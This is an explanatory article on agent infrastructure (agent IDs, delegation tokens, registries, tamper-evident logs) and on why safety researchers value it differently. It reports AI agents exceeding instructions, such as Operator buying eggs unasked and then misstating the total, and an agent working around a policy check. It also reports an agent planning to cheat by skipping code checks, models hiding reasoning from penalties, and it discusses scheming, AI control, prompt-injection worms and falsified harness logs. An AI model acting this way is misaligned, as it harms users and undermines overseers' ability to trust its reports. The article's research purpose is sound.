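# Agent IDs, logs, liability and protocols as AI safety research: why researchers disagree about their value

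## What agent infrastructure is and which dangers it is meant to meet

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions in the world with limited step-by-step supervision. It might book a flight, answer email, or write and run software. Agent infrastructure consists of the systems outside an agent that identify it, record what it does, tie its actions to a responsible person and govern how it deals with others. Most of its parts have older counterparts, such as number plates, browser certificates and escrow accounts. AI safety researchers, who try to prevent serious harm from AI systems, disagree about how much of their effort it deserves, largely because they fear different kinds of harm.

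### A purchase nobody asked for

Geoffrey Fowler's Washington Post article *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025) describes a small harm of this sort. Fowler asked Operator, an OpenAI agent that used a web browser, to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. He logged in to his grocery accounts so it could search, which also gave it access to his saved credit cards. Operator found eggs for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order, then went to the delivery service Instacart and bought a dozen for $13.19. A tip and priority, delivery, service and bag fees brought the bill to $31.43. Fowler had asked only for a search, and he learned of the purchase from an alert on his phone.

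He was better placed than most wronged users, because he knew which agent had acted and which company made it, and he could reconstruct some of what it had done. Even so, Operator told him the wrong total, $19.68, and he never found out why it placed the order. OpenAI had designed Operator to ask before any purchase. The company admitted that this safeguard had failed and said it was still examining why Operator sometimes did not ask.

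Other parties to such a purchase may know much less, and the shop may not even know that an agent was involved. Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, uses an ordinary browser, and Meta wrote that its browsing "will appear as your activity", according to Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026). Amazon blocked Muse that same month, giving as one reason that it does not identify itself. The bank may see what the agent spent but not what the shopper authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026).

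That missing instruction matters because US consumer law caps a cardholder's loss only on *unauthorised* charges, typically at $50 for a credit card. According to the legal commentary in Mondaq's *The Next AI Frontier*, it is unclear how a merchant could prove authorisation when software made the payment. Companies have begun to set their own rules, which differ. Thubron's *Target puts customers on the hook for AI shopping assistant errors* describes terms under which the retailer treats whatever an authorised shopping agent buys as the customer's own purchase, though the normal returns policy still applies. American Express has promised to protect eligible customers from charges caused by agent error, as CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* reported. The same report describes a startup founder who told an agent to get him a speaking slot at Davos, and it got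 him one for $30,000, which he could not afford.

In September 2026, six banks, including NatWest and Bank of America, complained that the allocation of liability is unclear and that disputes processes leave out some of the relevant parties, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026). One of their proposals would require disclosure when an agent is involved in a transaction, according to The Straits Times' *AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks, banks warn*. Such a rule needs a technical means of disclosure that both the shop and the bank can read and that does not depend on the agent's good behaviour. Agent infrastructure would supply tools of this sort.

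### The definition and the nine instruments

Chan, Wei and colleagues gave the concept its current form in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025). They define agent infrastructure as "technical systems and shared protocols external to agents" that are meant to shape how agents interact with their surroundings and what effects they have there. They exclude the memory and cloud computing that an agent needs to run. Many of the instruments apply to an agent *instance*, one running copy with its own user, history and tools, because two copies of the same model can serve different people and behave differently.

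The idea took shape over about two years. In 2023, papers by Chan and by Shavit, each with colleagues, offered definitions of an AI agent. Chan and his collaborators published two more papers in 2024. In *Alan Chan on Agent Infrastructure*, a podcast interview with Filan from shortly before the 2025 paper, Chan said that *Visibility into AI Agents* discussed in general terms what governments and civil society would need in order to know what agents are doing, and that *IDs for AI Systems* sketched how an identifier could work. He was very unsure how fast AI would improve, so he looked for measures that people with quite different beliefs about the future could accept, preferably ones with a track record in other fields.

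Chan and colleagues group the tools by three functions: attributing actions and other information to particular agents or people, shaping interactions, and detecting and remedying harm.

| Function | Instrument | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Identity binding | Links an agent or its actions to a legal person, such as a human or a company |
| | Certification | Makes, checks and withdraws claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use |
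| | Agent IDs | Identify an agent instance and carry information about it, including its certificates |
| Interaction | Agent channels | Keep agent traffic to a service apart from other traffic |
| | Oversight layers | Flag an agent's actions and let a person or a trusted system step in |
| | Inter-agent communication | Gives agents common rules and systems for exchanging messages |
| | Commitment devices | Enforce promises between agents, as escrow does between people |
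| Response | Incident reporting | Collects reports of harmful events from people and from other agents |
| | Rollbacks | Void or undo what an agent did |

An oversight layer would have held Fowler's order until he approved it, and a rollback would have cancelled it afterwards. Identity binding would have helped him little, since nobody doubted whose account it was. Binding matters when the agent belongs to a stranger, as when an agent makes a scam call. The person who receives the call has no account to look into and no company to complain to, so a link from the call to whoever controls the agent may be the only way to reach anybody.

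The instruments also differ in how many people must adopt them before they become useful. Chan and colleagues point out that oversight layers and rollbacks are useful to the first person who installs them, whereas an agent ID is useless until other parties recognise it.

### Changing the agent and changing its surroundings

Most technical safety research focuses on the AI system itself. Developers train a model to follow instructions, filter its training data, or try to make it forget dangerous knowledge. Interpretability researchers study a model's internal computations to find out what it has learned, hoping that developers can then correct it. Chan and colleagues call measures that alter the system "system-level interventions" and compare them to driver training. They compare infrastructure to traffic lights, roundabouts, emergency lanes and speed cameras, which change the road rather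 than the driver. Countries use both because even well-trained drivers make mistakes.

Chan told Filan that he saw infrastructure as an extra layer of protection in case work on the agent itself fails. Developers under competitive pressure may skip safer training. The training may also not carry over to new situations, since researchers do not understand well how models generalise. Chan did not claim that infrastructure is more robust than changing the agent, and he called such changes "useful and probably necessary".

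Shopping agents show fairly well the difference between a safeguard that depends on the agent and one that works separately from it. OpenAI's statement that Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations" suggests that the safeguard depended, at least in part, on Operator itself stopping to ask. Meta (2026) says a second agent, the Sentinel, checks what its agent Muse does. The two share a machine, with a system-level barrier between them. The Sentinel has to approve any action of Muse's before it can go out to the internet, and it asks the user for permission when needed. If the design works as Meta describes, Muse cannot complete a purchase without the Sentinel's approval, even if Muse fails to ask the user. However, this is Meta's account of its own product, and the Sentinel is also an AI system that can make mistakes.

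Filan complicated the road comparison by pointing out that road measures work in different ways. Bright lane markings help drivers who want to drive well, speed bumps slow everybody down, and number plates and cameras let the police find a bad driver later. Chan thought that the equivalent of lane markings, such as showing an agent the relevant law before each transaction, would work on agents that are in some sense law-abiding. He thought the equivalent of number plates could work even on bad agents, because other agents could refuse to deal with them. For speed bumps, he suggested limiting how many requests an agent can make or which tools it has.

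The value of an instrument depends on what the agent is like, and an agent ID, like a number plate, also depends on everyone else insisting on it. We can safely assume that people will insist on plates on the roads, where a car without them is conspicuous and can't copy itself to another road. A large part of the disagreement among researchers is about whether we can safely assume the same for very capable software.

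Researchers who worry about deceptive AI also build safeguards outside the model, so the two camps can't be separated by whether they work inside or outside it. The best-known example is AI control, a research programme associated with Redwood Research. It studies how a developer could get useful work from a powerful model that may be working against the developer, for instance by having a weaker but trusted model check its actions. Filan suggested that agent infrastructure looks like an externalised version of control. Chan, who called himself a "huge fan" of that work, agreed that a good control protocol could become infrastructure if everybody used it. Chan and colleagues also cite control research when they describe oversight layers. But a developer can impose control on its own model inside its own systems, while an ID scheme needs cooperation from shops, banks, rival developers and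 probably governments.

### Two families of danger

Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in them, without any sudden seizure of power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, explain it with a cup of coffee. A consumer in a rich country can reliably buy one, although the farmers, shippers and baristas who supply it act mostly out of self-interest. They serve her because she has money, which she has mainly because she can do useful work. Labour has received about 60 per cent of US national output for over a century. If AI systems do the work instead, workers lose that income by default, and firms and governments lose much of their reason to give people what they want.

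In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay comfortable while the economy increasingly serves purposes that have nothing to do with them. In the severe one, they cannot afford basic necessities. Both outcomes could happen even if every AI system obeyed its principal, the person or organisation it acts for.

Multi-agent risk is harm that arises from interactions between AI agents rather than from one agent alone. Chan and colleagues discuss a text "worm", a message whose hidden instructions hijack the agent that reads it and make that agent pass the message on. The company that runs the first agent never sees the damage at the second. Agents that cannot make binding promises may also fail to reach a deal that would have suited both the parties they represent. Even when agents cooperate well, they can harm everyone outside the arrangement.

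These two dangers differ in scale and speed, but researchers group them together because both arise from the relations between systems. Both could remain even if every agent were perfectly obedient.

The other family of dangers is scheming and takeover. A misaligned AI pursues goals its developer or principal did not intend. It schemes if it hides those goals from its developers so that it can pursue them later, which would mean behaving well in tests to avoid correction. Takeover means AI systems seizing power from humans by force, deception or sabotage. These dangers start inside a single model, or many copies of one, and the worst harm may come suddenly.

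Kulveit and colleagues, who argue for more attention to the slow danger, say that takeover scenarios and deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks and new bioweapons, have motivated most of the work on existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects). Misuse is separate from both takeover and the slow danger, but it is one of the clearest reasons for identity binding, since scammers who can't act anonymously have more to fear.

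According to Chan and colleagues, communication protocols and commitment devices matter most for failures of cooperation between agents, while oversight layers and rollbacks matter most for misuse and misalignment. They add that identity binding and agent IDs can help with both. They do not claim that these instruments protect against gradual disempowerment. To keep the subject manageable, they set aside "more diffuse potential impacts, such as widespread unemployment", and Kulveit and colleagues describe the displacement of human labour as the main cause of disempowerment in the economy. Defending IDs and logs as protection against gradual disempowerment therefore requires a further argument.

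### What the dispute is about

Researchers who worry mainly about gradual disempowerment or multi-agent risk often treat agent infrastructure as central safety work, because the harms they expect come from interactions among agents, people and institutions, which training a single model does not address. Researchers who worry mainly about scheming and takeover often give it low priority, because an AI that could fool its developers could probably also steal an ID, or act where nobody checks for one. Both groups can agree that agent IDs would help with fraud and still disagree about whether people trying to prevent a catastrophe should work on them.

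These camps are tendencies, and individual researchers can share the views of more than one. Chan, for example, did as much as anyone to launch the infrastructure agenda, but he also admires control research, and he told Filan he was "pretty confused about" what to prioritise. The 2025 paper takes no explicit stance on priorities either.

The sceptical side is also harder to document. Sceptics show their low opinion of infrastructure more through what they choose to work on than through published rebuttals, and choice of topic is weak evidence. Someone who spends a career on interpretability may think agent IDs are worthless against a scheming model, may think they are a good idea but a job for standards engineers and lawyers, or may never have thought much about them. The case against infrastructure has to be assembled mostly from what takeover-focused researchers believe about capable misaligned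 systems in general, and a defender can fairly object that few of them have argued against IDs or logs specifically.

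## Agent identity and what an ID can prove

An agent ID is worth having only if it proves something that a counterparty, such as a shop, a bank or another agent, could not easily find out otherwise. People use the word "identity" for four different proofs. Naming distinguishes one agent instance from all the others. Binding links that instance to a legal person. Certification attests to its properties, such as the model it runs on. Authorisation shows what its principal allowed it to do. A hotel might have any of these without the rest. It could be certain that the same agent contacted it on Monday and Tuesday without knowing whom the agent works for, or it could know the customer's name and passport number without knowing whether she wanted the room.

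### Who issues each proof

| Proof | Who issues it | How a counterparty checks it | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | The deployer or a registry | Tests a signature made with the instance's own key | The issuer deletes the entry and tells every service that relied on it |
| Binding | An identity provider or registry that has checked who the person is | Asks the issuer, or tests the issuer's signature | The issuer withdraws the credential |
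| Certification | An auditor, a testing body or the developer | Tests the certifier's signature and decides whether to trust the certifier | The certificate expires, or the certifier withdraws it |
| Authorisation | The principal, or an agent passing on part of its own authority | Tests the signature, then reads the limits and the expiry date | The permission expires, or the principal revokes it |

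All four depend on digital signatures. A signer has a pair of mathematically linked keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the other. Anybody with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed a message and that nobody has changed it since. A signature shows who made a claim, but anyone relying on the claim still has to trust the signer to be right.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines an ID as a container for a unique identifier and attributes attached to it, such as a record of past incidents. The identifier belongs to an instance, which for a chatbot is roughly one user's chat session, though regenerating an answer also creates a new instance. Older labels are less precise. A user account only separates one customer from another, and anybody can copy an AI system's name into a request.

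Ordinary encrypted web connections already prevent an attacker from altering an ID on its way to the counterparty, and signatures prevent him from forging a trusted issuer's ID. To stop him from attaching a genuine ID to his own agent, the issuer has to tie the ID to each thing the real agent sends.

It is already common for agents to have IDs that aren't bound to anyone accountable for them. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, allowed any agent software to register itself with a server and collect credentials. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, warns that this produces large numbers of anonymous clients with no link to a developer or an organisation. Even when an ID is bound, how much it proves depends on what the issuer linked the agent to, such as an email address or a government-checked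 identity.

Certification is the hardest of the four to achieve. Developers publish model cards, which describe a model's training and test results. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of about 80 sources, points out that a card gives no cryptographic guarantee that the model behind a given agent is the one it describes. Even a confirmed match would not establish how the agent will behave, because the same model can respond differently to the same input.

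Certifying an agent's properties would still help. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical doctor's agent that logs in to a patient portal with basic credentials. The portal sends everything, including a specialist's video assessment, which the agent cannot process because it only handles text. The agent produces a diagnosis without the video and adds a standard caveat that nobody reads. If the portal had received information about the agent's limits, it could have asked for a human to review the video.

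### Delegation, step by step

South and colleagues build their scheme on two protocols that most internet users have used. OAuth 2.0 lets someone give a calendar app permission to read her airline bookings without giving it her password. OpenID Connect adds a login step, so that a provider such as Google can confirm her identity to other sites. The scheme extends both protocols to agents.

1. The user logs in to an OpenID provider, which issues a *user ID token*, a signed statement about who she is.
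2. She registers her agent with the provider, or the company that supplies the agent does so in the background. The agent gets an *agent-ID token* with an identifier and, optionally, its documentation, abilities and known limits.
3. She signs a *delegation token*. It refers to the other two tokens, for example by a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the original. It also sets out what the agent may do, when the permission expires and where a service can check whether she has withdrawn it.
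4. The agent presents the tokens to a service. The service tests the signatures, confirms that the delegation token refers to this user and this agent, and reads the limits before it grants access.

Because the delegation token refers to one agent, a thief can't attach it to an agent of his own. But if he also steals the agent's private key, his requests will pass every check until the token expires or the user revokes it. The provider's signing key is much more valuable to a thief, because he can use it to make new tokens at will. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes an attack in which foreign hackers forged tokens with a stolen signing key, got into US government email accounts and took more than 60,000 messages from one agency.

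The limits in the delegation token matter at least as much as the names. Limits written in plain language can be ambiguous, as with "sensitive data", and an attacker can plant instructions in text the agent reads, which is called prompt injection. South and colleagues therefore want ordinary software to enforce a machine-readable list of resources. In their example, a user writes that the agent may use the "projectAlpha" folders but no financial ones. A language model turns this into formal access rules, and the user checks them before they take effect, though she may miss a mistake in the translation. If the service holding the files enforces the rules, they hold even when the agent is misaligned or an attacker has tricked it.

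That condition is hard to meet. If Geoffrey Fowler had been able to give Operator a token that allowed searching but not buying, and Instacart had enforced it, Operator could not have bought the $31 eggs. But Operator worked through a browser logged in to his accounts. According to South's white paper, agents that control a screen this way bypass the permission checks that companies build into their software interfaces. Even when agents use those interfaces, services often log their actions as if the user had taken them. South proposes a credential with separate fields for the user and the agent, so that the log shows both.

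### Tracing one bad sub-agent

Suppose Maria asks her agent to plan a weekend in Lisbon. A registry has checked who she is and recorded that the agent is hers. She signs a delegation token that lets the agent search for travel and hold up to two hotel rooms until Friday, but not pay for anything.

The agent creates three sub-agents, one each for flights, hotels and restaurants. Each gets its own key and a registry entry that lists the agent that created it. The parent agent signs a token for each sub-agent that grants fewer permissions than its own, so the hotel sub-agent can hold two rooms but has no permissions for flights. Otsuka and colleagues treat this narrowing as the defining constraint on delegation, meaning that each step may reduce an agent's permissions but must never add to them.

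The hotel sub-agent then holds two rooms at each of thirty hotels to keep its options open, and lets all of them lapse on Friday. A small guesthouse that turned other guests away wants to know who made the booking. The signature on the booking request shows that it came from whoever held the sub-agent's key. The guesthouse sends the identifier to the registry, whose operator traces the sub-agent to its parent agent and then to Maria. He can also check the two delegation tokens, which show what Maria allowed and what the parent agent passed on. He forwards the complaint to her and revokes the sub-agent's credential. From then on, any hotel that checks will reject the sub-agent, while the flight and restaurant sub-agents keep working.

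The guesthouse gets an answer, but the trace has limits. Each hotel received a request for two rooms, which was within the permitted amount, and none could see that the total was sixty. The tokens don't show whether Maria asked for sixty rooms, the parent agent gave a careless instruction, or a malicious web page hijacked the sub-agent. Finding out would require logs. If the parent agent had used an unregistered sub-agent, the guesthouse would have had no identifier to look up.

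The trace also depends on each sub-agent having its own key. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes the identity system that China has built for agents, in which sub-agents that share their parent's connection software also share its key. An investigator can then trace a request to the group but not to the member that sent it. Revoking the key would presumably stop every agent in the group.

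In 2024, Chan and colleagues proposed linking a sub-agent's ID to its "ancestor". Their example was a personalised influence campaign in which one agent creates many others and assigns each a person to persuade. Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for checking a chain of several delegations, and South's white paper lists the problem as unsolved. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) describes a format for such chains, but it is one author's proposal.

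### Pseudonyms with a tiered profile

A registry that told every hotel who a customer is would reveal far more than most bookings require. On 8 and 9 August 2026, the Center for AI Safety and Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University held a workshop for 25 people from universities, AI companies, standards bodies and regulators. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) reported the resulting design. Dan Hendrycks directs the centre, so at least one prominent safety organisation already regards agent identity as part of its work.

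The design starts with a *pairwise pseudonymous identifier*. To get one, an agent must register with a third party and tie itself to a principal. Like a number plate, the identifier reveals nothing by itself, but someone with a good reason can ask the registry who is responsible. "Pairwise" normally means that each counterparty sees a different identifier for the same agent, which stops companies from combining their records.

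The registry also holds an *agent profile*. Hadfield and colleagues want some contents to be standard: the models and suppliers behind the agent, the tests it has been through, its principal, and what it may do and who approved that. Counterparties decide how much to check. A shop selling a cheap item could ignore identity, a more cautious shop could confirm that an identifier exists, and a bank handling a large transfer could ask for particular parts of the profile. A neutral third party could keep the most sensitive data in escrow and release it only under legal process after an agent has caused harm.

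Hadfield and colleagues think the scheme could start with industry adoption, without a new law or government body. They also want requirements to rise with the stakes, so that an agent would have to show more before opening a bank account, renting AI chips or synthesising biological materials.

Two details need more attention than they get in the proposal. The agent, or whoever runs it, registers the profile, so an entry about safety tests proves little unless the tester has signed it. Pairwise identifiers would also have made Maria's case harder to spot, because each of the thirty hotels would have had a different identifier and comparing records would have revealed nothing in common. Only the registry operator could have noticed the pattern, so the scheme needs an operator who looks for such patterns, which means monitoring everybody's agents.

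### What stays the same when an agent is copied

A passport works because it describes a person's body, and each person has only one. "The agent" could refer to several things, which can change separately. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the model, the configuration built on it (such as its instructions and tools), the running process and the authority a principal has granted.

Suppose Maria's agent is copied to a second server together with its key. Both copies can sign as the same agent, and no counterparty can tell them apart. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that nobody can ensure an instance is unique without tying it to particular hardware. A registry could require a new key for every copy, but a dishonest operator would have no reason to comply. Copies can also exceed the authority that an honest user gave the original agent. If Maria allowed her agent to spend €500 and both copies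 inherit her token, they can spend €1,000 between them unless somebody keeps a shared total.

When an agent is forked, the copies develop differently, with separate memories and instructions. A sensible registry would attach the original's record up to the split to both branches. Otherwise an operator could get rid of a bad record by forking the agent and keeping the branch with a clean one. If two agents with different principals merge, both principals may have to answer for the result, and adding the agents' permissions together would give the merged agent more power than either principal agreed to. The safest rule is probably to cancel both delegations and ask both principals again.

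Replacing an agent's model is the most common case and in some ways the most awkward. Suppose a company replaces the model behind Maria's agent overnight. The agent keeps its name, key, memory, owner and permissions, but may behave quite differently the next morning. Any certificate based on tests of the old model should lapse. It is less clear whether Maria's delegation should lapse too, though she may have trusted the old model and never tried the new one. A successful prompt injection is worse still, because it can change the agent's behaviour without changing anything in its ID.

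Chan and colleagues largely avoid these puzzles by defining an instance so narrowly that almost any fork counts as a new one, which requires a huge number of IDs. Hadfield and colleagues want a protocol that tracks an agent's ancestry and permissions over time, whether the agent exists for 20 milliseconds or 20 years. Either approach can work for accountability, because a wronged party needs the chain of records to end at the same legal person, even if the agent itself changes. Binding an agent to a legal person therefore matters more than naming it. This makes a self-sovereign agent, which nobody owns and which pays for its own computing, a hard case, because a registry could name it and a tester could certify it, but there would be nobody to bind it to.

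### The surveillance objection

To certify a personal agent as safe, somebody has to inspect what shapes its behaviour, including its instructions and the information it works from. That could include the user's illnesses, her travel plans and whom she is seeing. An issuer that certified millions of agents would hold such details about all their users. Governments would want access to this information, or would want to be the issuer. Independent courts might limit such a system in some countries, but a large share of the world's population lives elsewhere.

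The objection also has a technical side. South and colleagues acknowledge that an OpenID provider that handles every login can see which services each agent uses and build a profile of its user. They suggest pseudonyms, or credentials that let an agent prove one fact without revealing the rest. Chan and colleagues add that once someone has obtained a user's identity, it is hard to stop them from passing it on.

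The distinction between binding and certification partly answers this concern. A registry that only binds agents to people needs a person's identity and a public key, not the agent's instructions. One could also require full IDs only for the agents of companies and governments, and let private users keep ordinary accounts whose records a court can order a company to disclose. That would protect Maria, but it would also protect a scammer who claims his agent is personal, and scams are among the main reasons for having IDs.

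Another approach is to bind every agent to a person but disclose who that person is only under legal process. The workshop's escrow is one version, and China's system is another, much further developed. China's system was due to open to the public in the third quarter of 2026. He et al., who describe it, include staff of three state bodies that run parts of it. They published before the launch, so they have no results from real use.

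Their design, *split-knowledge binding*, divides the link between agent and person into two halves. The user proves her identity to the Ministry of Public Security, partly through a face check. The ministry gives the State Information Center, a separate government body, a reference number and confirmation that she is a real person, but not her name. The centre then ties the reference number to her agent's public key and issues a credential. The ministry never sees the agent and the centre never sees the name, so neither can link the two alone. When a service requires accountability, the agent shows it fresh proof that the agent is linked to some verified person, and the service keeps the proof. If the agent does harm, a legal authority can order the centre to hand over the number and then order the ministry to match it to a name.

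This protects people from companies, because shops and platforms can't sell or leak a name they never had. A thief who breaks into one agency also gets only half of what he needs. But it leaves victims dependent on the authorities. Maria's guesthouse could never find out her name itself, and would have to persuade the authorities to pursue a few nights' lost bookings.

The system offers little protection against the state, as He and colleagues openly acknowledge. Both agencies belong to one government, and no technical control blocks an improper order. Each agency may log its own step, but no overseer can currently combine the two logs to audit a whole trace. The system doesn't notify the person traced. All of one user's agents share her reference number, so the centre can build a pseudonymous profile of her activity. He and colleagues concede that a cryptographic design requiring several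 parties to each contribute a key before anyone can recover a name would resist abuse better, but note that the state would probably appoint those parties too.

He and colleagues also offer a test for when escrow is justified. They would consider whether companies or the state pose the greater threat to the person, and would not use state escrow where courts can't restrain the authority that does the tracing. They apply the test to China but don't give a verdict, because they consider that a legal question outside their scope. So legal-process designs do much to address the worry about commercial tracking and leaks, but they do little about the worry about governments, because their protection depends on courts whose independence is in doubt.

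A genuine ID can also point to the wrong person. He and colleagues expect a black market in which people sell or lose their verified identities to those who want to hide behind them, because real-name schemes have always produced one. Every signature is then valid and the trace works as designed, but the investigator finds someone who was paid a small sum to register an agent she knows nothing about.

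### Where the standards stand

In April 2026 Otsuka and colleagues rated ten standards, regulations and guidance documents on how well they fit agents. They judged only one family, WIMSE and SPIFFE, ready for production use. These standards give each running program a short-lived certificate, which proves that the program connecting is a trusted one but not what it will do next. OAuth 2.0 handles a single delegation well but chains of delegations badly. A draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards, has a broader scope but still lacked key parts on security.

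South's white paper reached a similar view in October 2025. Existing protocols work when one organisation controls both the agent and the systems it uses, because the same administrators issue and check the credentials. They work poorly between organisations, and SPIFFE in particular relies on control of the machines a program runs on. This limits their use for attribution, because the harms for which people most need IDs usually involve strangers. Even within organisations, agents often lack their own identities. Otsuka and colleagues cite an industry figure that only 21.9 per cent of organisations treat agents as having them, and many of the rest run agents on shared access keys.

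In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has taken on much of the work of adapting these protocols. Its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper for comment in February 2026. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that NIST received about 650 responses, according to a conference talk by NIST's Ryan Galluzzo. Respondents disagreed about whether to adapt existing standards or invent new ones, with more favouring adaptation. NIST's modest first aims are to identify agents, tell them apart from people and establish who delegated what.

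In *Back to the Future*, a NIST blog post published in August, Fisher (2026) argued for building on established identity practice. Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI* reported that bad habits were returning in early deployments, such as sharing passwords with agents, issuing access keys that never change and asking people to approve too much. A Japanese account of the post, @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, also warns that agents may find exposed credentials and use them to widen their own access. It describes an alternative to constant approval requests, in which the user approves a "flight plan" beforehand and the system stops an agent that departs from it.

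NIST (2026) issued final guidelines on protecting access tokens on 15 September. Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, followed on 27 October with ten principles. According to the summary in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have an identity distinct from its user's and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. The rules that set its permissions should be separate from its own decision-making, and it should be unable to tamper with the log of its actions. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't yet fully meet every principle, and plans demonstrations in business and consumer settings before it publishes a practice guide.

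## Logs, tracing and reports of what agents did

The Lisbon guesthouse could use a registry to find Maria, but not to learn why her sub-agent held sixty rooms. Learning that would require a record of what the agents read, wrote and did, and a good reason to believe the record.

### What a useful record contains

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines an activity log as a record of all of an agent's inputs and outputs. These include the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the web pages and tool results the agent read, any reasoning it wrote out before acting, and its actions. Each entry also needs a time, an anonymised user and session identifier, and the model's identifier. The log needs separate entries for the software around the model, because the fault may lie there. For example, a coding agent may fail to fix a bug because that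 software didn't show it all the error messages.

A long log can still omit details an auditor needs. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a log that records a database call but not the query or the data that came back. In another example, an agent reads customer records and sends an email. The log omits that a policy check blocked the first version, that the agent reworded it and tried again, and that a person approved the second attempt. An auditor couldn't tell from this log whether the email was routine or the agent had worked around a rule.

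Logs can also easily omit permissions and messages between agents. If agent A gives a task to agent B, and B fetches private data, a log of only B's request makes B look like the source of the problem. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a similar gap in a draft standard before the Internet Engineering Task Force. The draft's minimum audit fields cover the action an agent requested but not the details that determine its effect, so a log could meet the minimum by recording that an agent sent an email but not to whom.

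The agent's written reasoning is often the most informative part of a log, though it doesn't always match the process that produced the action. Ezell and colleagues cite a test in which an OpenAI agent wrote out a plan to cheat by skipping some of the checks on its code. They also cite evidence that penalising a model for such reasoning can lead it to hide the bad behaviour.

### Who writes the log

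Engineers usually protect a log with a hash chain. Each entry includes a hash of the entry before it, so anyone who changes an old entry breaks the link to the next one. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design that checks agents' permissions on a separate machine, uses such a chain but notes that someone who controls the whole log can rewrite every entry and compute a new chain. To detect this, an outside party must hold a copy of the latest hash. The design also lets the operator comply with privacy rules that require deletion by erasing the private content of old entries but keeping their hashes, so others can still verify the chain.

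A hash chain can show that nobody changed a log entry after it was written, but not that the entry was true. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hearsay* on a coding agent's *harness*, the software that runs the agent and writes its log. They made the harness leave out one of the model's replies in 14 runs and insert a sentence the model never produced in another 14. All 28 false logs passed the hash chain's check.

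Logs can also be incomplete when nobody interferes with them. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, rejects any model reply that contains several tool calls and prompts the model for a single call, but it records neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found tool calls missing from the logs of 19 of 28 SWE-agent runs with one company's model. The logs looked complete, and the researchers noticed the gaps only because they had kept a second record outside the harness.

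That second record listed what passed between the harness and the model and which programs ran on the machine. Dai and colleagues compared it with the harness's log to find events that had been left out or made up. In one set of runs, with every rule fixed beforehand, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean logs. Readers who had only the harness's log did much worse. Two of the three AI models tested caught about half of the altered logs, and the third caught 85 per cent but also flagged 42 per cent of the clean ones. Human readers, by majority vote, caught 37 per cent.

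They also examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. This finding is somewhat uncertain because AI models judged the frameworks' source code and the human checks did not cover this question.

Zhao uses an invented case to show what a second record can prove. A firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent, the server that issues permissions and the mail gateway each keep a log. For one email, the agent's log shows a click on "confirm" in its own chat window, but the permission server's complete log contains no approval, which disproves the firm's claim. The agent's signed log also passes verification and lists three emails with attachments, while the gateway lists four from the same account. The agent or a person sharing the account could have sent the fourth,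 or the log could be faulty, so Zhao calls its status undecidable.

The case also shows that a claim like "every email had approval" is harder to prove than to disprove. One well-documented exception disproves it, but proving it requires a record that would have caught any exception. A log that only the agent's operator writes isn't enough, however well the operator seals it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) explains that even an append-only log requires outsiders to trust the operator who runs it. *Notarized Agents* (2026) therefore proposes that the service receiving an agent's action should sign the receipt. The agent never holds the signing key, so neither it nor its operator can forge the receipt.

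The law currently requires less than this. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically. This duty was delayed and will apply from December 2027 to listed high-risk uses and from August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. According to *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), the article does not require cryptographic protection against tampering. Zhao adds that it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them.

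### Half of the evidence on each side

Suppose a badly configured agent checks a shop's prices millions of times an hour and slows the site for everybody else. The shop can see the requests, their timing and the network addresses they came from, but not which company's model is behind them or which customer is paying for it. The *vendor*, the company that hosts the model and often also developed it, has logs that link every model call to an account. But those logs don't show what the agent did with the answers, and the vendor has no reason to single out this customer. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem and proposes a way to connect the shop's records to the vendor's. Investigators can already do this with subpoenas and platform records, but each case takes a lot of time.

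An agent ID would solve the same problem if the agent presented it and the shop checked it. The proposal by Chocron and colleagues needs no advance registration and no cooperation from the agent or its operator, but it does need an *authority*, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, that the vendor trusts to make requests.

1. **Place a signal.** The authority receives a complaint, works out what the agent reads and puts a recognisable signal there. If the agent answers messages, the authority can write to it. If not, the authority has to predict where the agent will go next and leave the signal there.
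2. **Ask the vendors.** The authority notes when the agent read the signal. It sends each participating vendor the signal and a narrow time window around that moment.
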